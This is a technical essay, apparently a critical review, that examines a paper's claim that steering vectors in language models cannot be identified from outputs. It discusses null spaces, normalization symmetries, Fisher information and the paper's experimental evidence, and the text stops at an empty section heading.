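Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and later layers take this vector as input. A skip connection carries the old vector past each layer unchanged, so one cannot choose a new A at every layer. If the stream changes from h to Ah, every layer's output to it must be multiplied by the same A. Godfrey and colleagues impose this condition on all layers joined by skip connections, and Deng and colleagues find the same constraint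 in image networks.

Normalization restricts A further. Before passing the stream's vector to a layer, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). If we first rotate (3, 4) by a quarter turn to (−4, 3), RMSNorm gives (−1.13, 0.85), which is the first result rotated by the same quarter turn, so the next layer's weights can undo the rotation.

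Stretching one coordinate before RMSNorm changes the network's function, even if the next weights shrink that coordinate by the same factor. If we double the first entry of (3, 4), RMSNorm turns (6, 4) into (1.18, 0.78), and halving the first entry afterwards gives (0.59, 0.78). This points in the same direction as the original output, (0.85, 1.13), but is only 0.69 times as long. For (0, 4), the same procedure leaves the output unchanged. Since the error depends on the input, no fixed change to the next weights can correct it.

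This leaves rotations, including reflections, and multiplication of the whole stream by one positive number, which RMSNorm removes. *ARO* (2026) describes the exact symmetry, which requires the same rotation in the token embeddings, every layer and the final map to the logits. The gains that RMSNorm usually applies to each coordinate would interfere with this symmetry, so *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) first absorbs them into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average entry. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites it as a linear centring step followed by RMSNorm, which restores the rotation symmetry.

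Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments, has 4,096 entries in its stream. An arbitrary 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million free numbers, and a rotation has about 8.4 million. In either case, the same transformation must be used throughout the network. Rotations also preserve angles, so two perpendicular steering vectors remain perpendicular in every rotated copy of the network. The matrix in the toy example did not preserve angles. It turned the perpendicular vectors (−1, 0) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 135 degrees apart.

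Transformers have other symmetries inside their layers. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves their dot products unchanged. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) cautions that such symmetries are exact for idealized linear parts of a head, and that biases and LayerNorm can restrict them. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) gives the largest symmetry group for multi-head attention but leaves the group for a whole transformer block to future study.

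Such symmetries may relate separately trained networks only approximately. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, allowing only a permutation and rescaling of units in between. At most layers this reduced accuracy by less than about 10%, but an unrestricted linear map preserved more of it. For transformers, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models of the same architecture trained from different random starts compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If so, a steering vector from one model works in another to the extent that the rotation leaves its direction unchanged, and otherwise the researcher has to rotate it first. The paper reports that the models' activations match after a rotation but their weights do not, so the models are not exact rotated copies of one another.

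## Steering vectors that produce the same outputs

If the network's weights are fixed, the only unknown is the vector added to a layer. Researchers usually make this vector from pairs of prompts that differ in the trait they want to control, a method called contrastive activation addition. One of Venkatesh and Kurapath's pairs consists of a request for a professional email summarizing quarterly performance and a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, records one layer's activation at the last token of each, and subtracts the informal activation from the formal one. Averaging these differences over many pairs gives the steering vector v.

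For example, suppose a layer's activation vector has three entries. Two formal prompts give the activations (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), and their informal versions give (2, 1, 2) and (0, 3, 2). Both differences are (1, 0, 0), so this is v. Steering at a strength of 2 adds 2v, which turns (3, 1, 2) into (5, 1, 2). A negative strength should make the text less formal.

### Two regimes and a definition

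Venkatesh and Kurapath consider two regimes. In the black-box regime, a researcher sees only prompts and the text the model generates. In the white-box single-layer regime, the researcher can also observe or change the activations at one layer, which is necessary for extracting a steering vector. Their main result concerns the white-box regime.

Their Definition 2 calls two steering vectors observationally equivalent in a regime if they give the same distribution to everything observable in that regime. For the white-box regime, they also write the condition as an equation. Let h(x) be the activation for prompt x, and let F be the function from activations to logits that the remaining layers compute. Then v and v′ are equivalent if

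F(h(x) + αv) = F(h(x) + αv′) for every prompt x and every strength α.

The verbal definition covers activations as well as outputs, but the equation compares only logits. The proof relies on the equation.

The white-box condition, as written in the equation, is almost the same as the black-box condition. Equal logits give equal probabilities, and therefore the same distribution of generated text. Conversely, the distribution of text determines the logits up to a constant added to all of them. The white-box condition is slightly stricter because it treats a vector that raises every logit by 1 as different from a vector that does nothing, although neither changes any probability.

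### The null-space proof

Proposition 1 of the paper states that every steering vector v is equivalent "under linearization" to infinitely many vectors that are not multiples of v.

1. For small α, the steered logits are approximately o(x) + αJv, where o(x) is the vector of unsteered logits and J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the layer's activation. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d entries of the activation.
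2. The null space of J has dimension d − rank(J). If the rank is less than d, the null space contains a nonzero vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0.
3. For any number β, let v′ = v + βv₀. Then Jv′ = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv.
4. The approximate logits in step 1 are therefore the same for v and v′ at every strength.
5. Each β gives a different v′. Unless v is itself a multiple of v₀, every nonzero β gives a vector that is not a multiple of v.

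Because of the exception in step 5, the proposition does not hold for every v. If the null space is a single line and v lies on it, the only vectors equivalent to v are on the same line. This hardly matters in practice, because such a v has no first-order effect on the output.

Suppose J has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so the logits of two tokens are h₁ + h₃ and h₂ + h₃. Suppose also that a third token's logit is always 0, so the probabilities determine the other two logits, as with the shopper who can pick neither fruit. The direction (1, 1, −1) is null because the fall in h₃ cancels the rise in h₁ for the first token and the rise in h₂ for the second.

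The vector (1, 0, 0) raises the first logit by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the null direction to it gives (2, 1, −1), which changes the logits by 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. If the starting activation is (3, 1, 2), whose logits are 5 and 3, adding the first vector gives (4, 1, 2) and adding the second gives (5, 2, 1). Both have logits of 6 and 3. Since the logits are linear in the activation, the approximation in step 1 is exact here, and the two vectors are equivalent for every starting activation and at every strength.

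The full equivalence class is the line (1, 0, 0) + β(1, 1, −1). Setting β = −1 gives (0, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0, 0) but has the same effect. Other vectors perpendicular to (1, 0, 0) have different effects. For example, (0, 1, 0) raises the second logit instead of the first. The shortest vector in the class is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). Researchers could agree to report the shortest vector, as some least-squares software does for the farmer's coefficients, but the outputs can't justify that choice because they are the same for every vector in the class.

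Venkatesh and Kurapath write that the equivalence class has infinite volume in the d-dimensional activation space. This is incorrect. The class has zero volume, just as a line in three dimensions has zero volume despite its infinite length. Even if infinitely many vectors were exactly equivalent to v, a vector drawn at random from the whole space would almost never be one of them.

### Large strengths

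Proposition 1 is weaker than Definition 2 requires, and it needs premises that the paper's stated assumptions do not guarantee. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge some of these gaps. The counterexamples below and the arguments about normalization are not from their paper.

Definition 2 covers every α, but step 1 of the proof holds only to first order. Suppose only one of a network's logits varies, and it equals h₁ + h₂². At the activation (0, 0), J = (1, 0), so (0, 1) is null and the proof treats (1, 0) and (1, 1) as equivalent. The logits they produce are close at a strength of 0.1 (0.1 and 0.11) but not at a strength of 1 (1 and 2). A zero slope at one point does not guarantee equivalence, just as zero information at θ = 0 did not make θ non-identifiable when the mean was θ³.

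Venkatesh and Kurapath say that the error is of order α² and leave the exact nonlinear case to future work. They add that the approximation is exact for ReLU layers as long as the same units stay active. However, a large enough strength can switch units on or off. For example, if the logit is h₁ + relu(h₂ − 1), steering from the activation (0, 0) with the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives the same logit up to a strength of 1, but gives logits of 2 and 3 at a strength of 2. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *FishBack*, a paper on choosing steering vectors, that their second-order analysis does not guarantee that null directions stay null beyond second order.

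Steering with v and v′ produces exactly the same logits if the Jacobian sends v₀ to zero at every point on the straight line from h + αv to h + αv′. That line runs in the direction v₀, so the logits stay constant along it. A direction therefore gives exact equivalence if it is null at every activation that steering can produce, rather than only at the unsteered one.

### Different prompts

The Jacobian depends on the prompt, so it should be written J(x). In the proof, v₀ comes from the null space of a single J, but the conclusion that v and v′ agree on all prompts requires v₀ to be in the null space of J(x) for every x.

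Suppose the first prompt has the Jacobian from the example above, with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and a second prompt has a Jacobian with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Venkatesh and Kurapath use the second matrix to illustrate a null space. The first null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1) and the second of the multiples of (0, 0, 1), so only the zero vector is in both.

On the second prompt, (1, 0, 0) changes the logits by 1 and 0, while (2, 1, −1) changes them by 2 and 1. Any two different vectors have different effects on at least one of the two prompts, so the steering vector is identifiable from the outputs of both prompts together, but not from either prompt alone.

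In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath recognize that the relevant set is the intersection of the null spaces. They argue that adding prompts does not shrink this intersection when all prompts "probe the same effective output subspace". That is correct, but whether a trained model meets this condition is an empirical question. They assume it does in their illustration, where every prompt measures dimensions 1 to 139 of Qwen2.5-3B's 2,048 and dimensions 140 to 2,048 remain null.

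The size of the shared null space depends at least as much on the overlap between prompts as on the rank of J(x) at each prompt. Suppose every J(x) had rank 57, the lowest effective rank they estimate for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. Each prompt would then have 4,039 null dimensions. If the same 57 dimensions affected the output for every prompt, all 4,039 null dimensions would be shared. If the 57 dimensions were unrelated from one prompt to the next, 72 prompts would leave no shared null direction, because 72 × 57 = 4,104, which exceeds 4,096.

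### Null and nearly null directions

Step 2 requires the rank of J to be less than d, but the paper assumes only that it is at least 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath give figures of about 50,000 tokens for a vocabulary and 2,000 to 8,000 entries for a layer, so J has far more rows than columns. They concede that its rank could be as high as d. If it is, the null space contains only the zero vector. For example, a network with two activation entries and three tokens whose logits are h₁, h₂ and 0 meets the rank assumption, but no two distinct steering vectors for it are equivalent.

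The argument for a lower rank relies on the effective rank. The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions, and the effective rank counts those above some threshold, such as 1% of the largest. If J has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.001), its effective rank is 1 but its rank is 2. The effects of the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) on the second logit differ by only 0.001 at a strength of 1, but by 1 at a strength of 1,000. The vectors are therefore not observationally equivalent, though they are hard to distinguish at ordinary strengths.

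Wang and colleagues report a near-null space in trained models rather than an exact null space. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, report large but finite ratios between the largest and smallest singular values of individual layers in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that no single layer completely erases a direction.

The normalization step before the logits can still create null directions. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the residual stream before each layer uses it, and once more before computing the logits. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the normalized input to any layer. The skip connections carry the added number to the end, where the final LayerNorm removes it. In GPT-2, v and v + c(1, 1, …, 1) are therefore equivalent for every prompt, strength and c. This holds without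 a linear approximation. The ambiguity has only one dimension, and a researcher can remove it by requiring the entries of v to sum to zero.

The argument does not apply to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the two models that Venkatesh and Kurapath test, because both use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the average. But RMSNorm does discard the length of its input, so just before the final RMSNorm, the direction of the current vector is null. Wang and colleagues prove that a layer with an invertible Jacobian preserves the dimension of the null space. So if the later layers have invertible Jacobians, there is a corresponding null direction at the layer where the researcher steers, and the rank of J is at most d − 1, ignoring the tiny constant that software adds to prevent division by zero.

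This null direction changes with the prompt. If one prompt gives (3, 4) before the final RMSNorm and another gives (4, −3), the null direction is (3, 4) for the first prompt and (4, −3) for the second, and no nonzero vector is a multiple of both. So RMSNorm supplies the null direction that step 2 needs for each prompt, but not one that all prompts share.

### Outputs and activations

The verbal statement and the equation in Definition 2 give different results. In the white-box regime, a researcher can recover the steering vector by subtracting the old activation from the new one and dividing by α. Under the verbal statement, then, no two different steering vectors are equivalent in this regime, whatever the null space of J.

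Proposition 1 therefore applies when somebody else adds the vector and the researcher sees only the logits. If the researcher also records the activations, each equivalence class contains only one vector.

A researcher might instead record the activations of some later layer. Wang and colleagues show that a direction is null at one layer exactly when the next layer's Jacobian maps it to a null direction there. Such a direction can change the activations of many layers before its effect disappears. In GPT-2, for example, a researcher could distinguish v from v + (1, 1, …, 1) by recording any later layer's residual stream, but not by recording the logits.

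### Scale and sign

Venkatesh and Kurapath count v and cv as the same direction for any nonzero c, because dividing α by c cancels the difference. When c = −1, this reverses the sign of α, so the outputs can't distinguish v from −v if α is unknown and could be positive or negative. They can once the sign of α is known, and it is then better to equate v and cv only for positive c. In the three-entry example, the vectors that match (1, 0, 0) up to strength are then c(1, 0, 0) + β(1, 1, −1) with c > 0. They form half of a plane, and the other half contains the vectors that lower the first logit.

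### The information matrix of a steering vector

Fisher information lets us check all prompts at once without linearizing the network. Suppose a researcher knows the strength α and wants to estimate v from tokens sampled from the steered model, one for each of many prompts.

Let z be the steered logits F(h(x) + αv), and p the probabilities that softmax gives them. The log-probability of the sampled token y is z_y − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its gradient with respect to z is e_y − p, where e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. A small change δ in v changes the logits by αJδ, with J evaluated at the steered activation, so the score for v is αJᵀ(e_y − p).

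The information matrix is the average of the score times its transpose. For a given prompt, only e_y is random, and the average of (e_y − p)(e_y − p)ᵀ is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. Averaging over prompts gives

I(v) = α² · E_x[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J].

For any direction w, the entries of Jw are the rates at which the logits change along w. wᵀI(v)w is α² times the variance of those entries for a token drawn from p, averaged over prompts. Since softmax gives every token a positive probability, the variance is zero only if all the entries are equal. The tokens therefore carry no first-order information about w exactly when, for almost every prompt, all the logits change at the same rate along w. This holds for the shared null directions of J and for directions that only add a common constant to the logits.

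Suppose the three tokens in the example are equally likely after steering. For the first prompt, the matrix is α²/9 times

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying it by (1, 1, −1) gives zero. For every unit vector perpendicular to that direction, the information is α²/3. If half of the prompts are like the second prompt, whose Jacobian has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the average matrix is nonsingular and the information for (1, 1, −1) is α²/9. If only one prompt in a thousand is like the second, the matrix is still nonsingular, but this information falls to about 0.0002α². The vector is then identifiable but hard to estimate, like the effect of nitrogen when the farmer treats one plot in a thousand differently.

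Wang and colleagues derive the same matrix without the factor α², call it the pullback Fisher metric, and use it to measure how much a known vector disturbs the output. For a small change δ to the activation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token distributions, a measure of how much they differ, is approximately ½δᵀGδ, where G is this matrix for a single prompt. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared this formula with measured changes in 99 cases across 11 models and found a median ratio of 1.000 between the two. The tokens therefore carry little information about an unknown component of v in the same directions in which adding a known vector barely changes the output.

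Venkatesh and Kurapath use a different information matrix. They assume that the observed logits have Gaussian noise with variance σ², which gives JᵀJ/σ² for one prompt. A model's logits hardly vary between runs, so it is unclear what this noise would represent. Their assumption also makes a constant added to every logit detectable, although it does not change the probabilities of sampled tokens.

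The pseudoinverse of the information matrix, used because the matrix has no inverse, gives a lower bound of zero on the variance of any unbiased estimate along a null direction, not the infinite bound they claim. They are still right that more data would not help in their linear model if all prompts share a null direction. The data then have the same distribution under v and v + v₀, so any estimator has the same average under both and cannot be unbiased for a quantity that differs between them.

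Rothenberg's theorem can supply part of what the linear proof lacks. To apply it, we treat the strength as a second input that varies along with the prompt, and average the Fisher information matrix over both. If the averaged matrix is nonsingular at v, no other vector near v gives the same next-token distributions. If its rank is below d and constant in a neighbourhood of v, and the network is smooth, then some vectors arbitrarily close to v give exactly the same distributions for every prompt and strength that occurs.

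A small positive eigenvalue means only that a component of v is hard to estimate. In the example with singular values of 1 and 0.001, the information in the two directions differs by a factor of about a million when the three tokens are equally likely. Estimating the second component as precisely as the first would therefore take about a million times as many tokens.

### The direction that a model uses for a concept

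A defender of the paper could best answer the objection that subtraction reveals v by saying that the unknown is the direction the model itself uses for a concept such as formality, and that the effects of steering are evidence about that direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath's setup contains something similar, since they assume a hidden variable z for the trait, write the activation as a function g(x, z) plus noise, and describe steering as an attempt to imitate a change in z. But this reply changes the estimand, because Definition 2 compares v with v′ and includes neither z nor g. The model's own direction therefore needs a separate definition.

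One could define the steering vector for formality as the average difference between the activations for formal and informal prompts. A white-box researcher can learn this average from enough prompts, and the null space of J doesn't affect it. But the average may reflect more than formality, because a professional email and a text to a friend also differ in medium and audience. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, note that pairs of prompts that vary in a single concept are hard to obtain.

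A behaviour may also not correspond to a single direction. If one pair of activations differs by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), the average difference is (½, ½), which matches neither. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how closely each pair's difference aligns with the average, and reports that closer alignment predicts more successful steering. When the differences point in similar directions, it treats the steering vector as an accurate linear approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

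Another definition starts from a probe, a vector β for which βᵀh plus a constant gives the log-odds that the concept is present. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) studies such probes at the layer that feeds softmax and defines a concept through pairs of outputs, such as "father" and "mother", that differ only in the concept. If such a probe exists, it is identifiable when the activations satisfy the same kind of rank condition as regression inputs.

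Park and colleagues point out that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, because a probe measures activations and a steering vector is a change to them. Suppose both are (1, 1), and the first activation entry is rescaled so that its values double, without changing what the network does. The steering vector becomes (2, 1), but the probe becomes (½, 1) because it has to give the same reading as before. The two vectors now point in different directions, so "the model's direction for formality" is ambiguous unless we specify whether it means a probe or a steering vector.

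A causal definition would identify the part of the activation through which the concept normally affects the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network in which outputs alone do not reveal this part. For an input x, the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, where h₂ and h₃ are the activation's second and third entries. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third carries the input to the output.

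Adding (0, ½, 0) or (0, 0, 1) raises the output by 1 for every input, so the two vectors are equivalent under the equation in Definition 2. However, only (0, 0, 1) changes the entry that the network normally uses. The same problem can arise in activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. Patching along (1, 1, 0) has the same effect as patching h₃, because it copies the variation in the first entry into the second. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the size of an intervention's effect from whether the intervention acts along the direction of the variable under study.

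In this network, a researcher could find the right entry by recording unsteered activations as well as outputs, since h₂ never varies and changing h₁ has no effect. The example supports Venkatesh and Kurapath's warning that behaviour alone does not show what a vector represents, but not the stronger conclusion that the model's direction is unidentifiable with white-box access, because that access lets a researcher observe more than behaviour.

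In one experiment, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem of definition by building synthetic data with known feature vectors and comparing each recovered direction with the true one. In a trained language model the true vectors are unknown, so a claim to have found its direction for formality can be tested only after someone specifies whether that direction is an average difference, a probe or a causal route to the output.

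## What experiments on steering vectors show

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on real models by altering steering vectors and checking whether the text changed. The latest version of the experiment covers five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they extracted a vector v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then drew a random direction and removed its component along v to get a perpendicular vector, v⊥. They steered each model with v and, separately, with v + v⊥ on 100 new prompts, and scored how strongly the outputs showed the trait.

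Cohen's d, the difference between two vectors' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, averaged 0.119 for one model and 0.131 for the other. By a common convention, values under 0.2 are negligible. If the scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.2 means that a random output from the higher-scoring vector scores higher than one from the other vector 56% of the time. At 0.119 the figure is 53%, and with no difference it would be 50%.

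Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude from trait scores that v and v + v⊥ are observationally equivalent. But equivalence requires the same distribution of outputs, and a trait score captures only a little of the information in each output. In a version of the paper with three traits (formality, politeness and humour), the score is a number from 0 to 1 based on marker words, sentence length and other features of style, so two very different emails can easily get the same score. Venkatesh and Kurapath call comparing scores a conservative test, because vectors with different scores must have different output distributions. That is true, but their conclusion requires vectors with the same scores to have the same output distribution, and they need not.

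Cohen's d also compares only averages, so it would be zero if v⊥ made half of the outputs more formal and the other half less formal by the same amount. The three-trait version therefore also reports correlations between the scores under v and under v + v⊥, which range from −0.03 to 0.41. These are low, but they should be compared with the correlation between two runs with the same vector, which random sampling of tokens would also lower.

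### Whether the test could have found a difference

The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of the null space use Venkatesh and Kurapath's figures but are not from their paper.

If two vectors gave the same distribution of scores and a researcher compared 100 independent scores from each, the absolute value of d would average about 0.11 by chance. The reported means could therefore be almost entirely noise if they also ignore the sign. With 1,000 independent scores from each vector, the chance average would be only about 0.04, so the reported means would suggest a small real difference. The three-trait version used ten outputs for each of 100 prompts, but outputs for the same prompt resemble each other, so the effective sample size is probably between 100 and 1,000. Reliably detecting a true d of 0.119 would take about 1,100 independent outputs from each vector.

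The result also depends on the length of v⊥, which is 1 in the main test. If v has length 10, then v + v⊥ has length 10.05 and points less than six degrees away from v. Vectors this similar would probably produce similar text even if the Jacobian had no null space. The three-trait version instead describes scaling v⊥ so that the new vector is about as long as v. Since adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, this is possible only if the added vector is short compared with v.

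It is also unclear how much v changed the scores. Any two vectors look equivalent on a score that neither changes. In the three-trait version, v⊥ alone achieved 95.6% to 101.5% of the result for v, and Venkatesh and Kurapath summarize such figures as 95–100% of the original steering efficacy. But there is no particular reason to expect a random direction to make text more formal, so the most likely explanation is that v barely changed the score from its unsteered level.

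Alternatively, v and v⊥ might each raise the score by a similar, substantial amount. Adding them should then raise it further, unless the score was already close to its maximum. The small d between v and v + v⊥ is evidence against this explanation.

One needs the unsteered score to rule out weak steering. Suppose steering with v gives 0.80 and steering with v + v⊥ gives 0.79. If the unsteered score is 0.50, steering has a large effect, and adding the random v⊥ preserves it. If the unsteered score is already 0.80, the two results provide almost no evidence about steering. Weak effects are common with related methods. *Steering off Course* tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families, and a large number of the models showed no improvement, while some got worse.

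Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared formality scores at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the three-trait version. The average scores under v and v + v⊥ differed by less than 0.022 in Qwen and 0.023 in Llama. Similar scores at a few strengths support only a claim of practical non-identifiability, at the precision of the scoring rule, though they write that the result "proves that non-identifiability is a structural property". At strength 0 neither vector has any effect, so the scores there should match apart from noise.

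### Other kinds of prompts

Exact equivalence would have to hold for every kind of prompt, so Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison with new topics (such as medicine and law), new genres (such as tweets and academic writing) and prompts about safety. They extracted a new vector for each kind of prompt. In the latest version of their paper, some values of d reached about 0.7, which means that an output from the higher-scoring vector outscores one from the other vector 69% of the time.

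The three-trait version gives 24 results, with d between 0.21 and 0.63, all above the main test's threshold of 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath still describe the effects as mostly small, reporting that 88% are below 0.5 and that the mean is 0.35. But the entries in their table have a mean of 0.37, and seven of the 24 (29%) are above 0.5.

In this table, d averages 0.34 for the original kind of prompt, so the change of prompts explains little of the increase over the main test. Smaller samples might explain it, because with only 11 independent outputs from each vector, d would average about 0.34 even if the vectors had identical effects. The table therefore doesn't show that the new prompts broke the equivalence.

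### Changes in the logits

Measuring the logits is a more direct test, because the equation in Definition 2 compares logits. In an appendix to the latest version, Venkatesh and Kurapath scaled v⊥ to the same length as v and measured how far each vector moved the logits. For formality in Qwen, v moved them by 43.73 and v⊥ by 40.93. For truthfulness, v moved them by 113.06 and v⊥ by 118.24.

v⊥ moved the logits about as far as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would have almost no effect at small strengths. In the linear approximation behind the proof of non-identifiability, v⊥ has the same effect whether or not v is also present, so v and v + v⊥ produce clearly different logits.

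The probabilities might differ less than the logits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, raising every logit by 0.18 would move the logit vector a distance of about 41 without changing any probability. A random direction is unlikely to produce only a uniform shift like this. Subtracting the average change across tokens before measuring the distance would remove any shift shared by all the logits.

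Venkatesh and Kurapath also divide the effect of v⊥ by the effect of a random vector, and in Qwen the ratio is near 0.71. This does not show that v⊥ lies partly in the null space, because a difference in length could produce the same ratio. Since v and v⊥ are perpendicular and equally long, v + v⊥ is √2 times as long as either. If the random vector were as long as v + v⊥ and the later layers responded equally to every direction, the effect of v⊥ would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the random vector's.

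The measured effects of v and v⊥ differ slightly, so the prediction varies a little by trait. If the effects combine like perpendicular lengths, a vector as long as v + v⊥ should move the logits by √(43.73² + 40.93²) = 59.9 for formality and by 163.6 for truthfulness, which gives predicted ratios of 0.68 and 0.72. Across the reported results, the random vector's effect is within 15% of such predictions, so the ratio is not evidence of a null space.

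Venkatesh and Kurapath offer another explanation for the similar trait scores. They compare v to a strong wind blowing steadily north and v⊥ to turbulence, which may have comparable energy but no consistent direction. On this account, v⊥ raises some logits and lowers others in no pattern related to formality, so the average score hardly changes. This is plausible and fits both the small d and the large logit changes. But it implies that the two vectors affect the output differently and that the score is too coarse to show it, so it does not explain why the vectors would be equivalent.

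### The estimate of the null space

In the latest version, Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate the size of the null space. They measured how activations vary across 200 prompts, derived an effective rank r from that variance, and treated the remaining directions as null. They define the null fraction as 1 − r/d, where d is here the number of entries in the activation. For Llama, with r = 57 and d = 4,096, this gives 98.6%, but the paper reports 94.3%. All six reported fractions equal 1 − r/1000.

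Even with the arithmetic corrected, this would not estimate the null space of J. The variance measures how activations differ between prompts, while J measures how the logits respond to a change in the activation. In the small network from the previous section, the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The second entry never varies, so an estimate based on variance would count it as null, but raising it by 1 raises the output by 2.

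The number of prompts also limits the result. Once their average is subtracted, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 independent directions. The formula would therefore classify at least 95% of Llama's directions and 90% of Qwen's as null, even if every direction affected the logits.

The logit measurements don't fit such a large null space either. Suppose only 139 of Qwen's 2,048 directions affected the logits, all equally, and v lay entirely in their span. A random perpendicular vector of the same length would then typically have √(139/2048), or 26%, of v's effect. The measured effects were 94% of v's for formality and 105% for truthfulness.

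The three-trait version estimated the null fraction at only 20–25%, assuming a rank of about 3,100 to 3,200 in Llama, and stated that its experiments had not measured the null space. A researcher could measure it by calculating the derivatives of the logits for many prompts, or by adding many vectors and recording how the logits change. Testing for directions that are null on every prompt would also require comparing the results across prompts.

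### Different vectors for the same trait

The experiments still support a weaker conclusion, that coarse trait scores do not determine a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors that two extraction methods produced for the same trait. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, while the differences in trait score were small.

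Two directions drawn uniformly at random in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so chance does not explain a cosine of −0.54. That value is still compatible with equivalence. In the earlier example with three activation entries, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, 2) both raise the first logit by 1 and leave the second unchanged, although their cosine is −⅓. But weak steering would also explain why two partly opposite vectors get similar scores.

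Experiments in which steering clearly works on average provide better evidence. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vectors extracted with each of seven types of prompt had a positive effect on average, but that the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. Vectors from different prompt types pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy to steer with the others.

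Average performance therefore doesn't determine the direction, even when steering has a real effect. This doesn't make the vectors observationally equivalent, because two vectors with the same average performance can change the answers to different questions. Comparing the answer probabilities question by question would be a stricter test of equivalence.

Changing a task's format can also reveal differences between vectors. *Causality ≠ Invariance* examines function vectors, which researchers extract from a prompt containing examples of a task and then use to make a model perform that task. For a single concept, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are nearly orthogonal. Each works best in the format it came from, so researchers can distinguish them by testing both formats.

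Measuring more than one behaviour can also distinguish vectors. *SteeringControl* (2025) evaluates five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, measuring both the behaviour each method is meant to change and others, such as commonsense morality. It reports that steering can severely entangle different concepts. Two vectors might therefore reduce harmful answers equally while having different effects on moral judgements.

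### Whether a vector that works represents the concept

If several directions produce a behaviour, one of them might still be the model's own representation of the concept. Shukla tested this using sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers label these directions, called features, with the concepts that seem to activate them. If a steering vector represents its concept, the matching feature should rank near the top when the vector is broken down into features.

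Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, using 950 concepts. In every combination of method and layer, the matching feature was among the top 20 features for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four in 950. None of these rates was significantly above chance after correction for the 20 combinations tested.

Some methods calculate a steering vector directly from activations. These vectors seemed to align with features, but most of those features concerned formatting and syntax. Other methods train the vector by gradient descent to produce the desired behaviour. The trained vectors had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly orthogonal to the features for the concepts.

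Shukla's results are strong evidence that a successful steering vector need not match a labelled feature. They are weaker evidence about whether the vector represents the concept, because the test uses the autoencoder's dictionary as its standard. If the concept is spread over many features, or a label is wrong, the test would miss a vector that does represent the concept.

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reaches a similar conclusion without using such a dictionary. In three language models that judged whether arithmetic statements were correct, a search found a subspace of activations that could steer wrong answers towards correct ones but did not appear to represent arithmetic truth. On new examples, a probe trained to read the correct answer from this subspace did no better than chance, while a probe trained to read the model's own prediction was always right.

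So the subspace encoded what the model was about to answer, not whether the statement was true. The two match whenever the model judges a statement correctly, so only its mistakes can distinguish them. If the researchers had tested only whether steering could correct answers, they would have had no reason to reject the interpretation that the subspace encoded truth.

### Activations that no prompt produces

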